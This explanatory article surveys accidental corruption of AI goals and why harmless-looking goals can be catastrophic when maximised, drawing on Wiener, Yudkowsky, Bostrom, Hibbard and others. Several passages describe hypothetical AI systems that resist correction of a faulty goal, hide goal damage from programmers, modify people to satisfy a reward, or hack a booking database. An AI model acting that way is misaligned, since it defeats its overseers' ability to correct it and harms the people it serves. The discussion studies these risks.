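# Accidental corruption of an AI's goals, and why harmless-looking goals can be catastrophic when maximised

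## Goals, optimisers and programs that change themselves

Goal corruption is an unintended change in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues, caused by an error. The error may be as small as a lost minus sign, a memory bit flipped by faulty hardware, or a careless edit that a program makes to its own instructions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), discussed such accidents at length and asked how a machine with benevolent goals might lose them through an ordinary bug. A related worry is that a harmless-looking goal could do great damage once a very capable system pursues it to the limit. The two problems are connected because a slightly corrupted goal is often nearly right, and the harm it does depends on what happens when a powerful system maximises it. In this debate, "catastrophic" means harm on the scale of civilisation or extinction,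 and no documented incident comes near that.

### Agents, utility functions and maximisers

The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), a theoretical paper, uses a less demanding definition. It defines an agent by its policy, a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on everything it has done and observed so far.

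A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Actions seldom guarantee an outcome, so the agent has to weigh each number by a probability. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, p(o|a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever available action has the highest expected utility.

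Suppose such a system runs a town's waterworks. It recognises three outcomes: clean water for everyone (utility 10), rationing (4) and a contaminated supply (0). It can choose from three plans.

| Plan | p(clean) | p(rationed) | p(contaminated) | Score under U | Score under 3U+7 | Score under −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the water and test it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9.4 | 35.2 | −9.4 |
| Treat it, skip the tests | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 28.0 | −7.0 |
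| Pump untreated river water | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 8.2 | −0.4 |

The first score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and the maximiser treats and tests. If someone replaces U with 3U + 7, every utility changes, but the plans stay in the same order because each plan's score is tripled and then increased by seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general rule that multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant never changes how options rank by expected utility.

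A minus sign multiplies U by a negative number, −1, so it reverses the ranking of plans. With −U as its goal, the waterworks pumps untreated river water. The rest of the machine is unchanged, so it forecasts contamination as well as before, but it now uses the forecast to choose the plan most likely to cause contamination.

The size of an edit doesn't determine how far the goal moves. The harmless change above rewrote every number, and the disastrous one added a single character. An error in one value may or may not change what the system does. If a typing mistake raises the utility of contaminated water from 0 to 5, the system still treats and tests. Above 8 it drops the tests, and above 11 it pumps from the river. An error can also change the system's choice while keeping the outcomes in the right order, because the choice depends on the differences between their utilities too. The Stanford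 Encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. With utilities of 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, by 4.4 to 4.

This model may not fit real systems well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences obey four consistency axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not require that function to be written down anywhere inside the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists serious problems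 with infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Yudkowsky stated the maximiser's rule, then added that a working mind would have to depart from it considerably because computing power is limited. Everitt and colleagues defend the idealisation as a limit that systems may approach as they become more intelligent. Much of the disagreement about nearly right goals is about how close a real machine would get to that limit.

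### Where the goal is

In the waterworks example, the goal is written in code, so a programmer can read it and find the minus sign. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. In these systems, "goal" can refer to several different things.

One is the reward, the number a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. In the formal model of Everitt and colleagues, a reward-seeking agent is a utility maximiser whose utility at each step equals the reward it has just received. The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks this picture is misleading when applied to trained networks. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as recognising rubbish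 and moving towards it. This process need not produce a robot that wants the button pressed. On this account, reward shapes a network's dispositions but does not specify what the network will pursue. Turner later limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient algorithms that do not use a model of the environment. The point remains disputed. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

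*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes between the ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), the design objective (what they use to build the system) and the revealed objective (what best describes the system's behaviour). It calls these "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour" for short. Mismatches can arise between the wishes and the blueprint, or between the blueprint and the behaviour.

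A reversed sign in a written utility function takes effect at the next decision, but a reversed sign in a reward affects a finished network only if it is trained further. The result then depends on how long that training runs and what the network had already learned. OpenAI made this second kind of error when it accidentally trained the language model GPT-2 on a reversed reward. Nobody can look up a trained network's goal and check its sign, as they could with a written utility function.

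### What self-modification means today

A program modifies itself when it changes its own code, weights or standing instructions, or builds its successor. Theoretical papers often assume an agent that can rewrite any part of itself at will. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption, and they distinguish changes to the policy (how the agent will choose) from changes to the utility function (how it will judge). As an example of a change to the utility function, they describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. They also count accidents, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer, so self-modification need not be intentional.

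Actual systems can change themselves only in more limited ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an underlying model, a context made up of prompts and memory, a set of tools, and an architecture that controls how these work together. A self-evolving agent changes one or more of these parts based on its own experience, with lasting effect on its behaviour. The survey describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration, not yet the norm.

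The easiest part to change is the harness, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it inputs, runs its tools and stores its results. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), a Chinese trade-press survey, describes several agents that rewrite their harness, tools and memory and keep the changes for later tasks, without changing the underlying model.

Agents can also edit their standing instructions, which come closer to being a goal in plain words. In *L3M* (2026), a software framework for agents that extend themselves, three text files hold an agent's working instructions, personality and lasting memories. These files form the top of the prompt that the agent reads when it starts. The agent may edit its own copy, but only a human command can change the shared original that other agents copy. The simulation in *MicroVerse* (2026) goes further by letting agents revise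 a profile of their own values, moral boundaries and goals. Its designers warn that the profile, the agent's behaviour and the model's underlying preferences may not match, so an edit to the profile may exaggerate a change in the agent's goals or fail to reflect one.

Weights are harder for a model to change. A model can produce data or feedback for its own further training, but according to Huxiu, models edit their own weights directly only in experiments. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) mainly distinguishes agents that evolve through text while their weights stay frozen from agents that train the change into their weights. The difference matters for undoing mistakes. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, observes that editing a self-description changes the instruction, while editing the weights changes whatever interprets it. A reviewer can compare two versions of a text file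 line by line and restore the old one. Memory is also readable, but its influence on later decisions is hard to see, and a change in weights shows up mostly in behaviour.

Tallam ran a small test of how much restoring the file helps. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had a self-description that called for careful, bounded answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories of users who liked speed, and then restored the original file but left the memories in place. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and one family of models, so the exact fraction deserves little weight. The mechanism is still plausible, and it means that correcting an error where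 it entered may not undo the changes it has since caused elsewhere.

The remaining route is for an AI to build its successor, and people still direct much of that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 reports that companies' AI systems write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the next generation of models, while humans set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full automation of this process. It also notes that each generation shapes the next more strongly as AI systems do more of the work, which means an undetected flaw in one model could pass to its successors.

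### Three places where an error can enter

The designers can specify the wrong goal. If the waterworks' utility function counts litres delivered but leaves out purity, the program may poison the town even if it has no bugs. Systems engineers look for this kind of fault by validation, which the Singapore Consensus describes as asking "did I build the right system?" The goal is also wrongly specified in the much-repeated scenario of a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

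A well-chosen goal can still be implemented incorrectly. Someone might drop a minus sign, or write one module so that high scores are good and another so that they are bad. Checking for such errors is called verification ("did I build the system right?"). Training can cause a similar failure without any coding error. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes how a network can receive correct feedback throughout training and still learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" for any gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, which includes both a missing sign and a badly chosen objective. The two are worth separating here because rereading the code can reveal the missing sign but may not reveal that the objective was badly chosen.

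Finally, a hardware fault, a botched update or a change the system makes to itself can later damage a goal that works. Tests before release cannot catch this later damage. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the extreme case of a system whose friendliness depends on a single bit, which a manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray then flips. He grants that this is very unlikely. His paper sorts routes to dangerous AI by time (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or from within the system itself). Accidental corruption covers every cause except "on purpose", though Yampolskiy considers deliberate malice the more important problem. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used his scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

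Yudkowsky distinguishes between a system failing to achieve its goals and a mutation of the goals themselves. If an AI running a waterworks misreads a sensor and contaminates the supply, it has failed by the standard of its own utility function, so it has a reason to find and correct the fault. Once the sign of that utility function has flipped, contamination counts as success, and the AI no longer has that reason.

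### What people disagree about

The arithmetic above shows that a small change to a written utility function can change the goal greatly. It doesn't establish how often real errors take that form, or whether anything comparable holds for a network whose dispositions are spread over billions of weights.

People also disagree about whether self-modification would preserve an error in an agent's goal or repair it. An agent that judges every proposed change by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal, even if it is faulty. Everitt and colleagues accept that such an agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its original utility function. Others expect a capable system to understand what its makers meant and to help fix the error.

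Yudkowsky expected a long run of crashes and harmless blunders before any error that ruined a system's goals, so there would be plenty of warning. But he also described a case in which nobody notices the damage before the system is clever enough to hide it.

The last dispute is over how bad the outcome is when something maximises a nearly right goal. Some hold that whatever the goal leaves out will be lost, and others that a nearly right goal gives a nearly good result. Even a very bad goal is not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance of recovery each need a separate explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

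## The case that a nearly right goal can be fatal

An instruction leaves out most of what the person giving it cares about, and a human helper usually fills the gaps without noticing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), warned that a machine would not. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt its owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also expected learning machines to help decide whether to launch a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, since nobody could train them on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice every interest the country had, "even that of national survival".

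Wiener worried about speed as much as wording. The checkers programs of his day could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training, and he concluded that people might not understand a machine's strategy until the machine had finished carrying it out. He compared the operators to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot feel the position of his legs. An off switch doesn't help much if "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, can't stop it and nearly drowns. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they can't effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

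Wiener's warning depends on people being unable to interfere effectively with the machine once it is running. If someone checks a bottle factory every week and can correct it, a slightly wrong goal wastes only a few days' glass. Later versions of the argument keep Wiener's structure and mostly add reasons to think that people would be unable to interfere, and that a goal that only resembled the intended one would be hard to spot.

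### The Riemann hypothesis scenario

Suppose someone gives an AI the harmless-looking goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis. To work on the problem, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity in the process. Yudkowsky discussed this scenario in 2001, when the hypothesis was an open conjecture. He listed it among the failures people asked him about most often, and he saw two ways it could happen.

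In one case, the AI has wider goals, including respect for people's rights, but doesn't look far enough ahead to see that its plan violates them. In one of his more hopeful arguments, Yudkowsky reasoned that a system clever enough to rebuild a solar system would notice the violation. In the other case, settling the hypothesis is the AI's highest goal, and perhaps its only one.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the second route rests on the difference between a goal and a subgoal, which is something a person wants for the sake of something else. A mathematician wants a proof out of curiosity, or for a career, or because other people will read it. These larger wants also limit what the mathematician will do to get the proof. If the programmers make the subgoal the machine's top goal, they leave out those limits. He called this a "lossy transmission" that omits the "parent-goal context", such as the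 fact that there must be someone to report the proof to, and that nobody wants one badly enough to kill six billion people. Once the machine has converted the solar system to get its proof, nobody is left to read it, so the proof no longer serves the purpose people wanted it for.

He thought people make this mistake because they are trying to keep control. An instruction that depends on context seems to have a loophole, and making it absolute seems to close it. But a system would need that context to recognise when the instruction has stopped serving its purpose. Making the instruction absolute doesn't make the machine any more likely to understand what its makers meant.

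Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that making the proof an AI's only goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and would break nearly every rule he had proposed. He did not present the scenario as a likely accident. It therefore gives little reason to worry about a competent team, unless such teams make the same mistake in forms that are harder to recognise. He said that subtler versions of the mistake were common among people worried about controlling AI, and the later arguments are mostly about those.

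### Why "just fill it" sets no stopping point

A proof seems to be a finite job, so the machine ought to stop once it has one. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky's organisation later became, showed why this doesn't follow by putting numbers on the sorcerer's apprentice. Suppose the enchanted broom is a maximiser whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The expected utility of any action a is then simply the chance that the cauldron ends up full:

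EU(a) = p(full | a) · 1 + p(not full | a) · 0 = p(full | a)

If the broom has filled the cauldron and is 99% sure of it, its score is 0.99. Checking the level and adding a little water might raise the chance to 0.999. The utility function doesn't penalise the extra work, so the broom acts to gain the additional 0.009. The next improvement is worth only 0.0009, but the gains stay above zero because the score can still rise until the broom is certain.

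The following table extends the example with invented plans. The last column shows what happens if the apprentice tries to fix the problem by penalising the broom by 0.001 for every step beyond the first filling.

| Plan | Extra steps | p(full) | Score under U | Score with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it and stop | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Check the level and top it up | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
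| Check, top up, and keep more brooms carrying water all night | 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Lock out everyone who might empty it | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9985 |

Without the penalty for each step, the broom floods the workshop because its utility function doesn't include the state of the floor. With the penalty, carrying water all night is no longer worthwhile, so the broom locks the doors instead, which takes one step and does more good per step than topping up. The penalty limits how much the broom does but doesn't fix the utility function's other omissions. Raising the penalty to 0.01 would make the broom stop after the first filling in this example, but only because none of these plans improves the odds by more than that.

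When the apprentice tells a helper to "just fill it", the word "just" implies that the helper should not go to great trouble or wreck anything, and should leave the other people in the building alone. Yudkowsky's mathematician kept these limits in mind but never wrote them down.

Yudkowsky also considered goals that might be finished for good. If nothing could undo a goal once the machine had achieved it, every later action would be equally worthless to the machine. He guessed that it would then stop acting, carry on with leftover subgoals or act at random. Filling a cauldron isn't such a goal, because somebody can tip the cauldron over. Proving a theorem seems closer, but a maximiser with even a slight doubt about its proof would keep going, because it can always become more confident by checking further, and more checking takes more hardware. Whether any real system would pursue a gain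 of one part in ten thousand depends on how closely it resembles an ideal maximiser, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

### Paperclips and perverse instantiation

The most famous example of a harmless goal taken to the limit comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He introduced it to make the narrow point that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It could have a "completely arbitrary" top goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing a goal system, resulting in a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

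Bostrom's paperclip example supports the claim that a maximiser can do enormous damage without being hostile, but nobody would call making paperclips close to what people want. In the same paper, Bostrom also worried about a near miss that gets less attention, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this kind of near miss "perverse instantiation", meaning that the machine satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates what the programmers meant. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out tampering with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure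 centres. Each amendment blocks only the route that somebody had already thought of. The machine chooses these grotesque plans because they score highest against its stated goal, not out of malice like the genies of folklore.

### Smiling faces and Hibbard's admission

Yudkowsky sorted such failures into two kinds in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. A technical failure means the code does not work as its makers think, although it runs exactly as written. He admitted that the two are hard to separate.

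His example of philosophical failure is a team that programs an AI to bring about its favourite political system. The team believes the system would make people happy, but that is an empirical prediction and could be false. An AI with the goal of making people happy could discover the error and change course, but this one could not, because its makers gave it the means as its goal and left out the end. This repeats the Riemann mistake, even though the team means well and has thought about its cause for years.

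Yudkowsky took his example of technical failure from a published proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence with those values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He compared the problem to an old story about an army network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but the kind of failure it describes is common.

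The 2008 chapter also explains why tests might miss such a flaw. While the machine is weak, it can produce what its network classifies as smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its makers hoped. It can make the molecular smiley faces only once it has the technology. By then, Yudkowsky argued, its makers can no longer change it without its consent.

A superintelligence may predict that its makers would be horrified by its actions, but the prediction won't change what it does unless the machine is built to act on it. Many people object that a superintelligence would know its makers had meant something else. Yudkowsky's answer was that "The code is the AI", so there is no separate mind that can inspect the program and reject it if it seems wrong. Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", and Yudkowsky regarded building a real one as a major technical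 challenge. It could fail in the same way as other goals. If the designers defined it as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the machine might rewrite the programmers' brains to be satisfied.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) rejected the smiley-face argument, objecting that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In Hibbard's design, people's expressions of agreement would go on training the part that recognised happiness, so a machine that mistook pictures for people could be corrected. This is a fair point about the example, because a detector that stops learning after the laboratory phase is easier to fool than the one Hibbard had proposed.

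Six years later, Hibbard himself found a different fault in his proposal, which by then required an AI to value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that such an AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiling faces was mistaken, but he called it moot given the real error, and he replaced the proposal with a new one.

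Hibbard's admission is a better argument than the smiley faces because it holds even if the machine recognises satisfaction perfectly and the altered people really are satisfied. Nothing in the goal counts against changing people in order to score well, and Hibbard missed this through three publications over seven years. But his reasoning concerns an ideal agent that maximises its reinforcement. As Turner argued, a trained network need not pursue the reward used to train it, so Hibbard's conclusion doesn't transfer directly to such a system.

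### Moral theories as machine goals

If "satisfaction" is too crude a goal, designers might look to moral philosophy for a better one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tested that idea with a thought experiment in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. An unstoppably powerful genie will return in fifty years and permanently enforce, everywhere, whatever consistent moral principles people give it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as its master tells it. The genie causes trouble because it can reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and because it is literal and recognises only precise specifications. Muehlhauser and Helm then used the thought experiment to test several moral theories.

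A machine built to follow hedonistic utilitarianism would try to maximise pleasure. If its designers define pleasure neurobiologically, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, the machine could rewire people to feel the maximum gloss while lying motionless on the ground. If they define it more broadly, as any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest possible number. A machine built to follow negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, could achieve this by killing everyone painlessly.

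A goal of satisfying people's desires lets people decide for themselves what is good, but a powerful machine could meet it by changing those desires. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that this would be easier than building a world that satisfied them all, since individuals have inconsistent preferences and one person's wishes often conflict with another's. Hibbard's problem and the failure of Yudkowsky's badly defined DWIM are the same. When a goal refers to human approval, a powerful machine can change the people who approve.

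Rules do no better in their account. If designers add a rule outside the machine's goals, it obstructs those goals, so the machine has reason to delete it or build a successor without it. If they put the rule among the goals, they must define "harm" and "human" exactly, which raises the same problem as pleasure did. Letting the machine infer principles from examples raises the tank problem again, because it may learn an accidental pattern that the examples share.

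Readers should be a little suspicious of the test because it is easy to apply and very hard to pass. Muehlhauser and Helm assume a machine that is powerful and literal, then look for a bad outcome that fits the wording of its goal. They call the cases "intuition pumps" and concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They list more than ten theories they didn't try, including Kantian and virtue theories. They also exclude the reinforcement learning systems of their day and assume a future machine with an explicit utility function over states of the world.

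Muehlhauser and Helm add psychological evidence that people would struggle to write down what they value. In one experiment, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then, by sleight of hand, gave some of them the photograph they had rejected. Few noticed, and those who didn't explained why they preferred it. One praised the smile of a woman he had not chosen, although the woman in his real choice looked solemn. This evidence is more relevant to whether designers could specify values by introspection than to whether a machine could learn them from a mass of human behaviour. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to give a machine the values people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer, but they left open how well this would work if those values were calculated imperfectly.

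### From missing values to a fragile future

The examples so far suggest that goals that sound good tend to be incomplete. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the stronger claim that a goal could include almost everything people care about and still lead to a future with almost nothing of value.

Yudkowsky imagined a mind with every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He pictured it finding one excellent experience and replaying it until the end of time. If the mind instead lacks the idea that feelings should be about something real, it enjoys the sense of discovery without discovering anything, and the sense of having helped a friend without helping one. If it doesn't value conscious experience, the universe may fill with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he was unsure whether an unconscious discoverer is possible.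 "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, adding at once that not every blow would do it. People who share the view often compare a nearly right goal to a telephone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect the caller to someone nearly the same as the person they wanted.

Yudkowsky argued that variety is useful only in limited amounts, so a capable mind need not rediscover boredom. An efficient maximiser tries new options as long as it expects to learn something worthwhile from them, and then spends most of its time on the best one found. Humans evolved a taste for novelty for its own sake, and he saw no reason for other minds to have it. A machine that lost this value would not regain it later, because it judges every proposed change by the values it still has.

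In the essay, Yudkowsky states this conclusion more than he proves it. He said that the full case rested on three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Each of his examples removes one entire component of value and leaves the others intact, so they don't show what happens when a goal gets the relative weight of two values slightly wrong. That error may be much milder. In the waterworks example, raising the utility of contaminated water from 0 to 5 changed nothing. Comparing a goal to a telephone number assumes that being nearly right doesn't help, because telephone numbers have no meaningful notion of "close". Goals may or may not be like that, and theorems about variables that a goal leaves out allow the question to be framed more exactly.

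In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gave the claim a more careful form. He uses "value fragility" for the idea that a small difference between two sets of values usually leads to a large difference in results under "extreme optimization". He thinks the idea "haunts" discussion of AI risk and encourages a background assumption that aligning a superintelligence requires extreme technical and ethical precision. His definition isn't specific to machines or humans, so if the claim is true in general, it applies to two people whose values differ slightly as much as to a person and an AI. In that case, "human values" are not a single safe target either.

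The argument's first requirement is extreme optimisation. The broom with a full cauldron is harmless if all it can do is carry another bucket. A goal that ignores the floor becomes dangerous when some available plans score slightly higher by ruining the floor and the system searches widely enough to find them. Much weaker optimisation can still cause milder trouble. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, applies the old worry to present-day AI agents. In one hypothetical case, an agent asked to book a flight finds it sold out on the airline's site and breaks into the booking database to force a reservation. In another, an agent told to save money on a phone plan tricks a stranger into paying the bill. The damage in these cases is small, but they require only an ordinary request, a determined agent and an unstated rule that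 any person would have taken for granted.

The argument also requires the missing value to be one whose loss ruins the outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses an earlier essay's claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort. This is similar to Yudkowsky's thesis, but a future could miss most of the achievable value without being a catastrophe, and could even be pleasant to live in. Extinction requires a further step, in which the system takes the matter, energy or power that people need to stay alive because its goal gives them too little weight. The paperclip and Riemann hypothesis examples include that step, but the boredom example doesn't. Forethought also warns against inferring that a narrow target must be hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying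 machine, but aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight and kept correcting their designs.

That comparison holds only while the designers can keep making corrections, so the argument's last premise is that nobody repairs the goal in time. Wiener thought the machine might act too fast for people to intervene. Yudkowsky's chapter adds that a machine smarter than its makers would probably win if it resisted them. It might resist because changing its goal would make its present goal harder to achieve. Bostrom found this reasoning reassuring, since it implies that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. He recommended giving machines an explicit top goal partly so that the reasoning would apply to them. But a machine would have the same reason to protect a mistaken goal. If Bostrom is right, the designers have to find the omission while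 they can still change the machine, but according to Yudkowsky, a flawed goal and a correct one can produce the same behaviour during that period.

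## The case that small errors are caught, corrected or harmless

A small error leads to catastrophe only if it stays hidden, the machine keeps acting on it even after learning that nobody wanted it, and the developers lose the chance to step in. Optimists dispute each of these conditions, and some also doubt that a trained network contains anything as easy to corrupt as a written goal. Their arguments are mostly independent, but the claim that errors will be caught conflicts with the claim that they are harmless, because developers get no warning from an error that does no harm.

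### Crashes before catastrophes

In 2001, Yudkowsky himself made one of the more detailed arguments for not worrying much about small errors. He expected the builders of a self-modifying AI to meet about a hundred innocent mistakes, in which the program fails by its own standard, like the misread sensor at the waterworks, before one that damaged its goals. He also expected several dozen unrecoverable crashes before any error ruined the goals, and several dozen blatant cases of ruined goals before one that slipped unnoticed into the source code. He concluded that if the builders had never seen a mistake ruin the AI's goals, they could be fairly confident that none had. In a footnote, he warned them not to relax, because they had only an estimate that the probability was low.

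One of his examples of a crash, in which an AI accidentally clears "bit five throughout memory", shows why this order is plausible. Computers store data in groups of eight bits, and this error would set the same bit to zero in every group. In stored text, it would turn small letters into capitals and remove the spaces. It would turn the AI's own instructions into mostly gibberish, and the program would stop. Most random damage also breaks the planner, because there are far more ways to do that than to leave it planning well for the wrong goal. A lost minus sign is unusual because the planner still works.

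Yudkowsky also asked how an error like that could get past an AI that checks its own plans. He wanted the AI to judge how far ahead each action needed checking, so that it would think harder about dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window than about opening a bottle of Coke. If the check measured how much each action affects, it would catch a single command to change a gigabyte of memory, but it could miss a million small decisions that each clear one 64-kilobyte block. He called this "autonomic blindness". He guessed that designers would solve it long before any AI could hurt anyone, but he didn't think a careful project should rely on that guess.

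He was also optimistic because an AI can refuse to act until it is competent. People take risks because they compete with other people who take risks, but an AI could wait weeks or years for better software. This depends on its owner being willing to wait, but companies that build AI also compete with rivals.

How much comfort the ordering gives depends on the ratio of obvious to silent failures. Take "several dozen" to mean 36, and suppose that errors arrive at random. The chance that the first error to ruin the goals is a silent one is then

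1 / (36 + 1) ≈ 2.7%

If the team learns from its early failures and stops making nine tenths of the obvious errors, the ratio of obvious to silent errors falls from 36 to 3.6. The chance that the next goal-ruining error is silent then rises to 1/4.6, or about 22%. Silent errors are no more common than before, but a year without obvious errors is much weaker evidence that all is well late in the project, when the system is most capable, than at the start.

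Yudkowsky saw that he could reverse his reassurances, and he called the result the "Nightmare Scenario". A young self-modifying AI makes an innocent error that "stomps the whole goal system flat", and the programmers don't notice. This requires unlucky timing, because the error must come after the AI can hide the problem from its programmers but before it can search its own code for mistakes. There is no such period if the AI learns to audit itself before it learns to deceive.

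He reversed the scenario again to find remedies. The builders could make the AI less prone to mistakes, make it harder for one error to destroy the whole goal system, get better at detecting errors as they happen, and improve the AI's ability to inspect its own goals. They could also ask the AI for help while its goals were still sound, so that a later, corrupted version would find it harder to conceal anything. The last idea is the most interesting because it doesn't need the corrupted version to cooperate.

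By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer trusted the confidence behind these views. His essay that year, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and worked out what they would have done. Even after accepting that an AI's goals needed careful design, he hadn't felt that failure was possible, much as a teenager who skips the seat belt doesn't believe in the accident. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he now thought that risk would have killed him however good his arguments were. His new rule was to stop until he positively knew it was safe to go on.

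The essay doesn't mention the ordering argument, which is a claim about which errors come first. The author's later distrust of the mood in which he made that claim doesn't make it false. He changed the standard he held it to. A 2.7% chance is reassuring only if the builders can survive being wrong. In the comments, one reader imagined an overflow error, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, raising the value an AI puts on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰. The machine would keep running, with an extreme preference for cheesecake. Another reader objected that nobody could work out how to make an AI safe without a concrete design to study, and that a team insisting on solving safety first would probably lose to a less careful one.

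### A clever machine would know what people meant

Many people's first reaction to the smiley-face machine is that anything so stupid couldn't be dangerous. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) turns that reaction into an argument. The nanny is an AI that is supposed to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore thought it incoherent to suppose that a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He pointed out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the drip.

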